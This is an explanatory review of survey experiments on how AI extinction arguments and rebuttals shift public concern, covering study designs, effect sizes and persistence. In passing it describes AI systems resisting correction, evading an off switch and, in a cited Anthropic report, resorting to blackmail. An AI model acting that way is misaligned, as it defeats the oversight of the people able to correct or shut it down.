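# Survey experiments on how AI extinction arguments and rebuttals shift public concern

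## What do these experiments measure, and how would we recognize moderation or polarization?

In survey experiments on AI extinction arguments, researchers show people an argument that advanced AI could end humanity or permanently disempower it, sometimes with a skeptical reply, and measure how their concern changes. Academics and advocacy groups have run these experiments since 2023. This report calls the argument an *extinction argument*, whether it is a text, headline, video or talk, and calls the reply a *rebuttal*. Exposure is *one-sided* when a person sees only one of these and *two-sided* when the person sees both.

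In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from the AI company Anthropic, accused the leading AI laboratories of gambling with people's lives. His post drew over 110 million views, according to the Axios article *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, backed Coxon and put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%. AI researchers call such an estimate *p(doom)*, meaning a person's stated probability that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, has put his at 10–20%. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that at the end of September, 73% of US adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

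High concern in a single poll doesn't show that a viral warning caused it, because people may have been concerned already. Experiments are designed to test whether such a warning changes people's views.

### The extinction argument and the replies to it

The most prominent version concerns AI systems that pursue goals of their own. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs it roughly as follows. People find it hard to specify exactly what they want an AI system to do, so it may pursue a goal its makers did not intend. Almost any goal gives a system reason to keep running, acquire resources and protect the goal from change. A system that can improve its own design might also quickly surpass human ability. By the time people noticed the mistake, the system would resist correction and could outplan them.

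Other arguments lead to the same conclusion. For example, AI might help malicious people build biological weapons, with no rogue system involved. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* gives counterarguments to each of its ten. One argument compares AI to a new species that would dominate humans as humans dominate other animals; a counterargument is that human dominance may come more from accumulated culture than from individual cleverness. An experimenter has to choose among these arguments, and the choice probably matters. When Quinnipiac University Poll asked adults which worried them more, 52% named humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% named autonomous AI agents. A result from a text about rogue AI may therefore not carry over to one about weapons.

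One common reply is that the danger is speculative, or that people could control it. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell has called AI destroying humanity "very unlikely and speculative". The psychologist Steven Pinker says people should simply not build a doomsday computer, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, asked in 2016 whether humans wouldn't notice the threat and turn the machines off. Schmidt has since voiced concern about existential risk, mainly from malicious use. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that an off switch would help once a superintelligence existed, since a system far better than people at planning and persuasion could probably get around it. They take more seriously the decisions people make before that point.

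The other common reply is that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, misinformation and lost privacy. Critics have made this argument in the media since 2023. Someone could put p(doom) at 20% and still think that public debate should focus on present harms. The distraction argument could therefore lower the priority readers give to extinction without changing their p(doom), and an experiment that measured only p(doom) would miss this effect.

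### A sentence that became a survey question

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that "[m]itigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signers included Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both Turing Award winners, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (Center for AI Safety, 2023) gives the full text.

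Pollsters soon began asking people whether they agreed with the CAIS statement on AI. Rethink Priorities estimated that 59% of the US public agreed and 26% disagreed, figures it repeats in *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*. Agreement has varied widely across samples. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites 70% agreement among US voters in July 2023 and about 40% among Harvard undergraduates in 2024. In the paper's own sample of people attending a talk on AI extinction at Harvard, 93% agreed before the talk began.

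Disagreement with the sentence is hard to interpret because a respondent may reject its comparison of AI with nuclear war and still favor action on AI risk. When Rethink Priorities asked a new sample to explain their answers, 36% of those who disagreed mentioned that other priorities were more important, and many of them objected specifically to the comparison with nuclear war. Of those who disagreed, 23% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, 22% thought AI was not a threat yet, and 9% expected it to stay under human control. Members of the public therefore produce versions of both standard replies unprompted.

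### How the studies separate a message's effect from everything else

In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign respondents to different versions of a survey and compare their answers. *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments*, a guide from EGAP, a network of social scientists, explains that this *randomized comparison* works because chance formed the groups, so researchers can attribute differences in their answers to what each group saw, plus random noise. For example, a computer could randomly choose which of 2,000 respondents read an article about AI takeover.

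A *control group* provides the baseline. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and the United Kingdom. One group read five headlines about AI as an existential threat, another read about immediate harms, another read about benefits, and the control group read no headlines. The difference between the existential-threat group and the control group measures the effect of reading extinction headlines rather than none. The difference between the existential-threat group and the benefits group comes closer to measuring the effect of the extinction content itself, because both groups read about AI.

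A *pre-post design* asks the same people the same question before and after exposure. Kestin and Soares did this at the Harvard event, where Soares gave the talk and Kestin then raised counterarguments in a moderated conversation. Among the 89 people who answered both times, mean p(doom) rose from 50.5% to 56.9% in about an hour. There was no control group, so the rise may reflect the arguments, second thoughts about an unfamiliar question, or social pressure to report a higher number after such a talk, which Kestin and Soares acknowledge.

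Researchers can combine the approaches by asking everyone twice and randomizing what they see in between. *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects* (Clifford, Sheagley and Piston, 2021) compared designs across six studies and found that asking twice tended to give the same results as asking once, with substantially greater precision. If first and second answers correlate at 0.8, adjusting for the first removes 64% of the variance in the second (0.8 squared), so a study needs little more than a third as many respondents for the same precision. The first answer also shows who was skeptical and who was worried beforehand, which researchers must know to tell whether the two groups moved apart. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Design* cautions that an opening question may hint at what the researchers hope to find, but the six studies suggest that this is usually a small problem.

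*Preregistration* means writing down the hypotheses before seeing the data, so that researchers cannot present a lucky result as the one they set out to test. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, among them that extinction headlines distract people from present harms. Even with preregistration, 69 tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce three or four false positives on average if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi therefore also report p-values corrected for the number of tests. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the message did nothing. For one increase in AI's rated capability to cause existential harm, the p-value rose from 0.04 to 0.25 after correction.

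Even with random assignment, an experiment may show no effect from a message that once changed minds if the control group has already met it in ordinary life. The EGAP guide calls such respondents "pretreated". This must be a larger worry for AI studies after September 2026 than for those of 2023. Effects found in a questionnaire may also fail to appear outside it. The guide cites research on voters and corruption in which survey and field experiments in the same setting produced very different results.

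### "Concern" can mean several things

In early 2023 the polling company YouGov asked Americans how concerned they were that AI might end the human race; 18% were very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned. Rethink Priorities pointed out that respondents could have been reporting how probable they thought this was, how bad it would be, or how anxious they felt. In April 2023 it put separate questions to 2,444 US adults. These are its population estimates:

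| What the question measured | Answer | Share of US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | AI extinction at least moderately likely within 10 years | 9% |
| Probability | AI extinction at least moderately likely within 50 years | 22% |
| Worry | Worries at least a fair amount in daily life about AI's negative effects | 28% |
| Ranking of threats | AI is the most likely cause of human extinction | 4% |
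| Policy support | Supports a pause on some AI research | 51% |
| Policy support | Supports a federal regulator for AI | 70% |

The levels are out of date, but they show that the same people at the same moment can look nearly indifferent or strongly in favor of intervention, depending on the question. The Quinnipiac University Poll found a similar gap in 2026, when 86% of adults supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards and 73% were concerned about human survival. At least 13% therefore backed the standards without reporting that concern.

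*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public opinion in nine countries, found that people who saw more risk in AI were more supportive of military AI, contrary to its preregistered expectation. One explanation it offers is that some people worry about AI because they think it is powerful, and want their own side to have it. This correlation does not show what would happen if a message made someone more worried, but it makes it unsafe to assume that a rise in worry brings a matching rise in support for restrictions.

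After their first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi realized that asking what AI was "capable of causing" might mix how likely an outcome was with how serious it would be. They then asked separately about capability, likelihood within ten years, and impact if the outcome occurred. In their third experiment, respondents rated existential risks well below immediate harms on capability and likelihood, but about the same on impact. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants to sign a petition for responsible AI development, which measures action rather than stated support.

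Some measures can't show much increase in concern because many respondents already choose the top answer. At the Harvard event, the median p(doom) rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, while the median answer on global priority was "strongly agree" both before and after. Unequal response ranges also make shifts harder to compare. Kestin and Soares offered seven such ranges, so a shift of one range could mean 5 percentage points near the ends or 20 in the middle.

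A more basic objection is that asking about extinction plants the idea. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main US scientific society for AI, declined to take part in a survey of AI researchers for this reason. The objection applies most to polls that report a level of concern. In a randomized comparison, both groups answer the same question, so any effect of the wording largely cancels when researchers subtract one group's average from the other's. It may not cancel fully, because a leading question could alarm the control group, leaving less room for the message to increase concern.

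### Offset, convergence, polarization and backfire

The change in average concern, the usual summary, is not enough to show whether views moderated or polarized. In an invented example, a worried group starts with a p(doom) of 40% and an equally large skeptical group starts with 5%. Everyone then reads an extinction argument and a rebuttal. The table gives two possible results.

| Invented example | Worried group | Skeptical group | Overall mean | Gap |
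|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reading | 40% | 5% | 22.5% | 35 points |
| After reading, result A | 30% | 12% | 21% | 18 points |
| After reading, result B | 43% | 2% | 22.5% | 41 points |

In result A, people's views have moved closer together, which is *convergence*. In result B, the groups have moved further apart, which is *polarization* whatever happens to the average. Because the average alone can't show whether groups have polarized, a researcher who looked only at the mean would report a drop of 1.5 points in result A and no change in result B, and might well conclude that little had happened in either.

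A rebuttal *offsets* an extinction argument when it cancels some or all of the concern that the argument alone would have raised. Testing for this requires a group that sees only the argument. Suppose that in the invented case this group ended at a mean of 28.5% while a control group stayed at 22.5%, so the argument alone added 6 percentage points. The rebuttal offset half of that rise if people who read both sides ended at 25.5%, and all of it if they ended at 22.5%. Result B would therefore count as both a complete offset and polarization. Without the argument-only group, a flat average could equally mean that the argument had no effect.

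*Backfire* occurs when a message moves people in the opposite direction from the one intended, compared with people who did not see it. If skeptics who read only the extinction argument fell to 2% while skeptics in the control group stayed at 5%, the argument would have backfired among skeptics, even if the overall average rose. Polarization can occur without backfire. If the argument raised the worried group from 40% to 50% and the skeptical group from 5% to 6%, both groups would have moved in the intended direction, but the gap between them would have grown from 35 points to 44.

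Convergence can also appear when the message has no effect. If researchers sort people by their first answer, some people will be in the worried group only because they guessed hastily, and they tend to give a more ordinary number the second time. This is called regression to the mean, and researchers can estimate its size with a control group that answers twice without reading the message. If the control group's gap shrank from 35 points to 30, then only 12 of the 17 points of convergence in result A would be due to the reading, and the polarization in result B would be 11 points instead of 6.

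Whether a message appears to moderate or polarize opinion can also depend on how researchers group people. They can divide people by starting opinion, political party or prior knowledge, and a message may narrow one gap while widening another. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) argues that population averages can also hide subgroups with quite different combinations of worries about AI.

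Outside experiments, American liberals and conservatives have grown further apart in their concern about AI ending humanity. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023, compared with 61% and 44% in 2026. The gap grew from 3 points to 17, almost entirely because liberals became more concerned. But nobody assigned either group to hear extinction arguments, so we can't tell from the trend whether those arguments or something else caused the split.

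## How much does an extinction argument on its own raise concern, and does the effect last?

People who have just read or watched an extinction argument usually report more concern than before, often by about a tenth of the answer scale. This increase is the baseline for judging a rebuttal, which can offset only the concern that the argument raised. The evidence for the increase is uneven because the earliest studies had no control group, and several of the randomized experiments used texts that mixed extinction with other harms or barely mentioned it. None of the researchers reported following up with participants to see whether the concern lasted.

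### The first studies had no control group

The Existential Risk Observatory, an advocacy group, ran ten surveys in December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release. It recruited 50 people for each survey through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The participants lived in the United States or the Netherlands. Each group read one news article or watched one video about extinction risk from AI. Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction in the next century, both before and after seeing the item. Across all 500 people, the mean estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

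Participants also ranked the events they thought could cause extinction, both before and after. The researchers counted anyone who moved AI up the ranking, or mentioned it only the second time, as more aware of the risk. By this measure, 40% of participants became more aware, and the share ranged from 26% to 64% depending on the item.

That second measure could rise without much persuasion. Someone who has just watched a video about AI will probably think of AI when asked to name threats, whether or not they find it more threatening. The scoring also grouped people who moved AI down the ranking with people who did not change, so random changes in answers could only increase the count of people who had become more aware. The 6.8-point rise in the mean probability is better evidence, because people who lowered their estimates pulled the mean down.

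In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory repeated the exercise with seven new items and 350 US residents, and added a question about concern on a scale from 0 to 10. The increases varied a good deal:

| Item | Rise in mean extinction probability | Rise in mean concern (0–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Time article by Eliezer Yudkowsky | 11 points | 1.3 |
| CNBC | 9 points | 1.3 |
| CNN | 9 points | 1.5 |
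| The Economist | about 8 points | 1.5 |
| Fox News video | about 8 points | 0.7 |
| Fox News article | about 4 points | 0.9 |
| Time article by Barten and Yampolskiy | about 4 points | 1.3 |

The Existential Risk Observatory suggested that trusted outlets persuade people more. Over 80% of participants expressed some trust in The Economist, CNBC, CNN and Time, compared with 55% and 62% in the two Fox News surveys. The concern column fits this explanation fairly well, but the probability column doesn't. The Fox News video raised probability estimates about as much as The Economist did, and the effects of the two Time articles differed by 7 points. Only 50 people saw each item, and the items differed in length, argument and speaker as well as outlet, so it's hard to say why one worked better than another.

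The median estimate moved less than the mean for several items, including CNN and both Fox News items. Much of the average rise may therefore come from a minority of participants who raised their estimates a lot, while the typical participant's estimate changed only a little.

As at the Harvard event, there was no control group, so the rise may partly reflect people reconsidering a hasty first answer. Someone might type 5% without much thought and settle on 10% after ten minutes on the subject, but might have done the same after ten minutes with an article about volcanoes. Clifford and colleagues found that asking twice rarely changes a treatment effect, but their finding concerns differences between randomly formed groups, so it doesn't rule out this explanation.

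Before seeing any material, 6.9% of participants in the December 2022 round named AI as a possible cause of extinction, compared with 12.3% in the April 2023 round. The Existential Risk Observatory attributed the increase to news coverage of ChatGPT, but part of it may come from who took part, since only the first round included Dutch participants.

### Participants may guess what the researcher wants

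When participants answer a question about AI extinction, watch a video on the topic and then see the same question again, they can easily guess the study's purpose. Some will raise their answer to be helpful, or because leaving it unchanged feels like admitting they weren't paying attention. Psychologists call this a *demand effect*, and researchers can't distinguish it from persuasion with a before-and-after survey.

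The problem is most severe in a pilot study by Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety. Wilson had 100 people spend about three minutes reading one of four short texts about catastrophic AI risk, then asked how the reading had affected their concern. 79% reported more concern, and 21% said they were much more concerned. Participants hadn't stated their concern beforehand, so these figures depend on how accurately they judged the change. Someone who had been worried for years might well have chosen "more concerned" to show agreement with the text. Twenty of the participants were Wilson's friends and relatives, who presumably knew which answer would please.

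The pilot can't establish Wilson's conclusion that public perceptions of catastrophic AI risk are very easy to influence. Its one randomized comparison was between the four texts. A story about humans gradually losing control produced the largest average increase, and an explanation of how AI systems pursue goals too literally produced the smallest. With about 25 readers per text, chance could easily have produced differences of this size (p = 0.18).

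Random assignment deals with second thoughts and careless first answers, because these should be equally common in every group. It does not fully deal with demand effects, because people who read a frightening article get a strong hint about what the researcher hopes to find, while a control group that reads nothing gets none. Researchers could reduce this problem by measuring something that requires participants to spend time or money, or by asking again weeks later in a survey that looks unrelated.

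### Randomized comparisons also find a rise

The randomized experiment that most directly tested messages about catastrophic AI risk was part of a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford. It divided 1,200 Americans into a control group and three groups that each read a different article. All three articles explained that future AI systems might cause a catastrophe, either through malicious use or by escaping human control. One focused on the danger, another emphasized promising efforts to reduce it, and the third moved from fear to hope.

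Participants then rated the existential risk from AI from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high). The frightening article raised ratings most, followed by the mixed article and then the hopeful one. Of those who read the frightening article, 9% chose the highest rating, compared with 2% of the control group. They were also about a third as likely as the control group to choose the lowest rating. Because participants were assigned to groups at random, this difference means the article raised concern among some people who would otherwise have dismissed the risk, as well as among people who were already worried.

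Policy views followed a different pattern. All three articles raised support for a federal agency to regulate AI. The hopeful article raised it slightly more than the others, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Support for a six-month pause on some AI development rose most after the frightening article. One likely reason for the different pattern is that readers of the hopeful article had more faith that regulation would work. They also found their article more credible. This explanation is less certain than the main results because the experiment randomized the articles but not the beliefs and emotions that people reported afterward.

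The hopeful article accepted that the danger was real, so it was not a rebuttal. The comparison shows that two texts making the same basic case can raise perceived risk by different amounts depending on what surrounds the warning. But there was only one article of each kind, so some other difference in the writing may be responsible. The dissertation also acknowledges testing many outcomes without firm hypotheses, which makes its individual results less reliable than those of a preregistered experiment.

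Much shorter messages have much smaller effects. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, published in 2021, tested single sentences in a nationally representative online survey. Some participants read that AI could improve lives and solve many problems, while others read a "Pandora's box" sentence warning that AI could "spell the end of humanity". Support for developing AI was 59% after the optimistic sentence, 55% after the warning, and 58% with neither. Adding pictures of menacing robots from films made no detectable difference.

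In May 2024 another team tested mock news articles, a format closer to ordinary news. Everyone in a US sample, matched to the census on age, education and other characteristics, read a one-sentence definition of AI. Two randomly chosen groups also read an article of about 400 words, on either AI's benefits or its risks for jobs, health care, public safety and education. Participants answered on seven-point scales. Compared with the definition alone, the risk article lowered expectations of AI's effects on people's lives by 0.80 points, and the benefits article raised them by 0.40. The risk article also reduced support for developing AI by 0.67 points and raised support for federal regulation by 0.21.

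Readers could guess what the researchers might want just as easily from the benefits article, but it shifted their views only half as much. If people were only trying to please the researchers, the two articles should have had roughly equal effects, so part of the shift was probably genuine. But the researchers removed anyone in the article groups who spent less than 30 seconds on the article, and the control group had no article to skim, so the comparison is partly between attentive readers and people in general. These removals may help explain why 1,330 people remained in the control group and only 877 in the risk group.

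The more serious limitation is that the 2024 article was mostly about job losses, surveillance and schoolchildren who never learn to write. The results show that a critical article can change opinions about AI, but not that an extinction argument can. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, found that a negative message about AI's environmental impact also raised support for regulation among Americans. When support for regulation rises after people read an extinction article, some of the rise may therefore come from the article being unfavorable to AI, rather than from its argument about extinction.

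To isolate the effect of extinction content, researchers need to compare it with a warning about another harm, which Hoes and Gilardi's headline experiments allow. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the least effective theme.

### Readers of a catastrophe packet turned against AI, but their fear of losing control is harder to read

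In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether describing AI in human terms changes what people think of it. They randomly assigned Americans without a computing background to read one of five packets. Four neutrally explained either language models or recommendation systems, in human-like or plainer wording. The researchers added the fifth, "Doomsday", to check that a single reading session could change opinions at all. They chose frightening material for it partly because of the 2024 experiment.

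The Doomsday packet contained excerpts from the Center for AI Safety's overview of catastrophic AI risks, a New York Times article about Geoffrey Hinton's warnings, and a report from Anthropic on experiments in which AI models resorted to blackmail. It ran to seven or eight pages, much more than a headline or a short article. The researchers know that the participants they included understood the material, because each had to answer at least seven of nine comprehension questions correctly. Of 100 participants, 97 did.

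Hou and colleagues randomly assigned the packets, but they judged this packet's effect by comparing its readers' answers before and after they read it. The table also shows results for the four neutral groups. All three scales span four points from lowest to highest.

| Outcome | Doomsday readers before | After | Change | Change in the four neutral groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's impact on society (higher is more positive) | 2.25 | 1.85 | −0.40 | +0.05 to +0.13 |
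| What safety testing can achieve (higher is more) | 2.17 | 1.85 | −0.32 | +0.13 to +0.27 |
| Humans may lose control (higher is more agreement) | 3.21 | 3.07 | −0.14 | −0.75 to −0.29 |

They measured the strength of the evidence with *Bayes factors*. A Bayes factor is how many times more probable the data are if opinions changed than if they didn't. Values above 10 counted as strong evidence, and values between one-third and 3 as inconclusive. The Bayes factor was about 147,000 for AI's impact on society and 37 for safety testing. For loss of control it was 0.68, which is inconclusive.

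Average agreement fell in every group, even though losing control of AI was a main theme of the packet. This is probably because Hou and colleagues used different statements before and after the reading. Beforehand, participants considered fairly mild claims, such as that humans may become overly reliant on AI for important decisions. Afterward, they considered stronger ones, such as that humans may no longer be able to turn advanced systems off. Fewer people will agree with the stronger claims, so the average should fall even if nobody's opinion has changed.

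Agreement fell least among the Doomsday readers, by 0.14 points, compared with an average of about 0.55 across the neutral groups. Since the researchers assigned the packets at random, the difference of about 0.4 points suggests that the Doomsday packet increased fear of losing control compared with neutral reading. The gap was much smaller, between 0.15 and 0.27 points, for the neutral packets about language models. Those packets included an article about how nobody fully understands such models, which could itself have made readers uneasy about control.

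Subtracting the neutral groups' changes also makes the other two effects larger. Readers of the neutral packets became slightly more positive about AI's impact and about safety testing, so the Doomsday readers' change on each question was about half a point lower than the neutral groups' change. However, Hou and colleagues did not report a test of these differences, and the comprehension questions excluded 3% of the Doomsday readers but 19% of those who read the plainly worded packet on language models.

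The Doomsday packet hardly changed some opinions. The evidence favored no change in whom its readers held responsible when AI causes harm, though the result for blaming the AI system itself was inconclusive. It also favored little or no change in whether they expected AI to replace human workers. If participants had just been giving whatever answer seemed most critical of AI, these opinions might have shifted too.

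### Extra detail and expert readers

If an extinction argument persuades people because it explains the danger, a fuller explanation should persuade them more. In October 2025, *What concerns people about AI?* by Travis M. tested this with 403 Americans and 16 possible concerns, ranging from scams to superintelligence. A random half of the participants read a one-sentence definition of each concern, and the other half also read a longer description with examples. The longer description of superintelligence described an AI told to make as much money as possible, which might seize the planet's resources and prevent anyone from stopping it. This could mean "the end of all life on earth", according to the description.

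The fuller descriptions raised average concern by 0.14 points on a scale from 0 to 4, which was not statistically significant. Travis M. took this as evidence that more information does little to change people's concern, and suggested that many participants may have already known too much about AI, or been too concerned, for the text to add much. About three-quarters said they already had at least moderate knowledge of AI.

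But the result is weak evidence about extinction arguments in particular, because it is an average over 16 topics. If the superintelligence text had raised concern about superintelligence by a full point and the other texts had had no effect, the average would have risen by only 0.06. The short definition also mentioned that a superintelligence might shape civilization in ways harmful to humanity, so the comparison measures what extra detail adds to a one-sentence warning. That one sentence may produce much of a warning's effect, but the 2021 experiment gives some reason to doubt this, since its one-sentence warning had very little effect.

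AI experts might be harder to move than the public because they have their own reasons for believing or dismissing the argument. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with research or professional experience in machine learning and randomly assigned each one a short reading. Three of the readings were warnings:

- an excerpt by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, explaining why AI systems might pursue the wrong goals
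- an essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy about dangerous technologies, most of it not about AI
- a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher

The fourth, which served as the baseline, was a WIRED article about preventing malicious uses of AI that did not mention extinction.

Participants rated their agreement with nine statements before and after reading. Afterward, they were slightly less likely to agree that people overstate catastrophic risks and slightly more likely to agree that technical researchers should be concerned about them. Field graphs the change for each reading without giving figures, and calls the changes minor and the data too weak to establish an effect. The warnings and the WIRED article produced similar responses. Participants found Russell's excerpt the most convincing of the four, but it did not clearly change their opinions.

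Field found that 63% of the experts had little or no familiarity with *instrumental convergence*, the term for the extinction argument's claim that almost any goal gives a system reason to protect itself and acquire resources. At least part of Russell's case may therefore have been new to many of them. Field's explanation is that experts hold one of two stable worldviews, seeing AI either as a tool that people control or as an agent that they might fail to control, and that a short text rarely changes either view.

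The study may also have been too small to detect an effect. Only 87 participants reached the questions after the reading, about 22 per text. Before reading, answers about whether people overstate catastrophic risks had a standard deviation of 1.19 on the five-point scale, so the difference between two groups of 22 would have a standard error of about 0.36 points (1.19 × √(2/22)). Adjusting for people's first answers would reduce this, but Field could still have missed an effect as large as the one among the Doomsday readers. One question also had limited room for change, since 77% of the experts already agreed that technical researchers should be concerned.

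### How large are these effects?

The studies used different scales, so it helps to express each change as a percentage of the distance between the lowest and highest answers.

| Study | Comparison | Outcome | Change as share of scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential Risk Observatory, 2022 | Before and after, no control | Probability of extinction | 7% |
| Existential Risk Observatory, 2023 | Before and after, no control | Concern | 7–15% |
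| Mock news article, 2024 | Randomized | Expected effects of AI | 13% |
| Hou and colleagues | Before and after within one group | AI's impact on society | 10% |
| Travis M. | Randomized, long text against short | Concern across 16 topics | 3.5%, not significant |

A text at least as long as an article typically moves answers by around a tenth of the scale. The randomized 2024 experiment found an effect at least as large as most of the uncontrolled studies did, which makes it less likely that the earlier increases came entirely from respondents reconsidering their answers. But the agreement could be a coincidence, since the studies measured different things and only the Existential Risk Observatory's surveys asked directly for a probability of extinction.

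The effect may also have changed in size as people became familiar with the argument. Hou and colleagues collected their data between January and May 2026, when many people would already have heard warnings about AI, and still found clear changes. Nobody has yet published a comparable experiment conducted after September 2026, when warnings by Jacob Coxon and others reached a far larger audience.

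### Does the concern last?

All the changes above appeared within minutes of reading. The Existential Risk Observatory did not measure how long its effect lasted, but noted that about half of such effects tended to persist in previous research. Field listed the lack of any later measurement as a limitation. The best available guide is therefore research on persuasion about other subjects, some of which suggests that effects fade much faster.

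In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people rate their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discuss it by text with a human or an AI trying to persuade them, and rate it again. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics. In the first experiment, the conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. Champion debaters moved people by 8.3 points more than the control conversation did, and AI systems by about 13. When the researchers contacted participants again later, about 14% of the AI systems' original effect remained, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

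Suppose the articles and videos caused the whole 6.8-point rise in the 2022 surveys. People's estimates would stay about 3.4 points higher if half of the rise persisted, but only about 1 point higher if 14% did. A survey would need thousands of participants to detect a 1-point difference reliably. The effect of extinction arguments may fade at a different rate from either of these, because extinction is more frightening than most policy proposals and many people will have thought less about it. That could make a first encounter more memorable, but it could also make people's new opinion easier to displace.

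Concern might fade for several reasons. People give extra weight to considerations they have just read about in an article, but a week later other considerations compete for their attention. Some of the original effect may also have been a demand effect, which would probably weaken once the article was no longer fresh and its connection to the questions was less obvious. If a follow-up found no remaining effect, we could not tell from that alone whether people had changed their minds and drifted back or had never really changed them.

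Concern might instead last if a short message leads people to seek out more information. In the Oxford experiment, people who read the frightening or the hopeful article were slightly more likely than the control group to say they intended to look for information about AI risks and discuss them with others, though people often don't do what they intend.

Outside an experiment, people also encounter the same argument repeatedly, so an article whose effect fades within a month might still matter if another one arrives every week. The closest evidence is *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a field experiment in which repeated, covert persuasion by chatbots did little to change people's views. Repeated extinction arguments could have a larger effect, because an open warning from a well-known scientist is very different from a chatbot slipping political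 claims into conversation.

A more direct problem is that survey researchers choose what people read, whereas outside a survey people can ignore a persuasive message. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* argues that experiments with assigned exposure therefore probably overstate the danger of persuasion by chatbots. Hou and colleagues assigned participants the Doomsday packet, paid them $16.50 and tested them on what they had read. Few people who come across an extinction argument online will read eight pages of it that carefully, and those who do are probably more interested in the subject than most.

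## What happens when a rebuttal is shown beside the argument?

Outside surveys, people who read an extinction argument often also see a reply to it, in the same article or in the comments below. The reply might cancel the rise in concern, make no difference, or leave people less worried than before. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that randomly assigns people to read an extinction argument with or without a rebuttal. The closest substitute is a small 2024 survey in which the researchers first listed counterarguments under each argument and later removed them.

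### Estimates mostly fell with counterarguments and rose slightly without them

Katja Grace and Nathan Young ran the survey after writing AI Impacts' list of ten arguments. They were curious whether the arguments they found least convincing would also fail to convince the public. Grace reported the results in AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, where she called the survey "small and scrappy". About 570 Americans took part over four rounds, 500 of them in the main round. AI Impacts recruited them through Positly, a website that finds participants for online studies.

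Participants first estimated the probability that very advanced AI, if developed, would drive humans extinct or substantially disempower them. They then read one of eleven short arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the probability again. Grace and Young added the eleventh argument as a control, and its only claim was that AI might contribute a great deal to music production.

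The first results confused Grace and Young because many participants called the argument fairly compelling and then lowered their p(doom). One rated an argument 4 out of 5 but lowered their estimate from 26% to 0%, explaining that most people expect the technology to turn out well. Grace and Young suspected that the counterarguments were causing the drops, so they removed them in the second and fourth rounds, and estimates then rose on average.

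| | Moved up | Moved down | Did not move |
|---|---|---|---|
| With counterarguments (40 people) | 7 (18%) | 21 (53%) | 12 (30%) |
| Main round, without counterarguments (500 people) | 20% | 15% | 65% |

A *sign test* shows whether chance could easily produce splits like these, ignoring people who did not move. If movement up and down were equally likely, 28 people would split 21 to 7 or more unevenly, in either direction, about 1.3% of the time (p = 0.013). In the main round, 20% and 15% of 500 people are about 100 and 75, which gives a p-value of about 0.07. AI Impacts rounded those percentages, so the exact counts could put the p-value anywhere from about 0.03 to 0.13. The evidence that people tended to move down when they saw counterarguments is therefore stronger than the evidence that they tended to move up without them, despite the far smaller sample.

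Neither test compares the two conditions with each other. Among people who changed their estimate, 25% raised it in the round with counterarguments, compared with 57% in the main round. If both groups were equally likely to raise their estimates, a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The gap is therefore probably not due to chance, and the counterarguments are the obvious explanation. But people were not randomly assigned to the rounds, so any other difference between the rounds could also explain it.

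The sign test also doesn't measure how far people moved. A participant who went from 20% to 19% counts the same as the one who went from 26% to 0%. AI Impacts reports how many people who saw counterarguments moved in each direction, but not how far their mean fell. In the main round, the mean rose by about 1.3 percentage points among people who read one of the ten real arguments. The rise was about five times as large after the Existential Risk Observatory's articles and videos, which were much longer.

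### The answer format changed the results, and a text about music did well

Participants gave their probabilities by typing a number, moving a slider or clicking a button for a range such as 5–25%. AI Impacts found that people using the slider changed their answers much more often, in both directions. That is probably because it's hard to hit the same point twice without remembering the number. People using buttons gave substantially lower probabilities before reading anything. Young suggested that the buttons for "less than 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable.

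The format could therefore have produced some of the reversal. Someone who starts at 50% has more room to come down than someone who starts at 3%. If more of the early participants used a format that encouraged high first answers, more of them might have moved down regardless of what they read. AI Impacts does not report whether the mix of formats changed between rounds. It may have, because 70% of the people who saw counterarguments changed their estimate, twice the share in the main round. Reading both sides may have given them more to think about, but using a slider would also have made them more likely to change their estimates.

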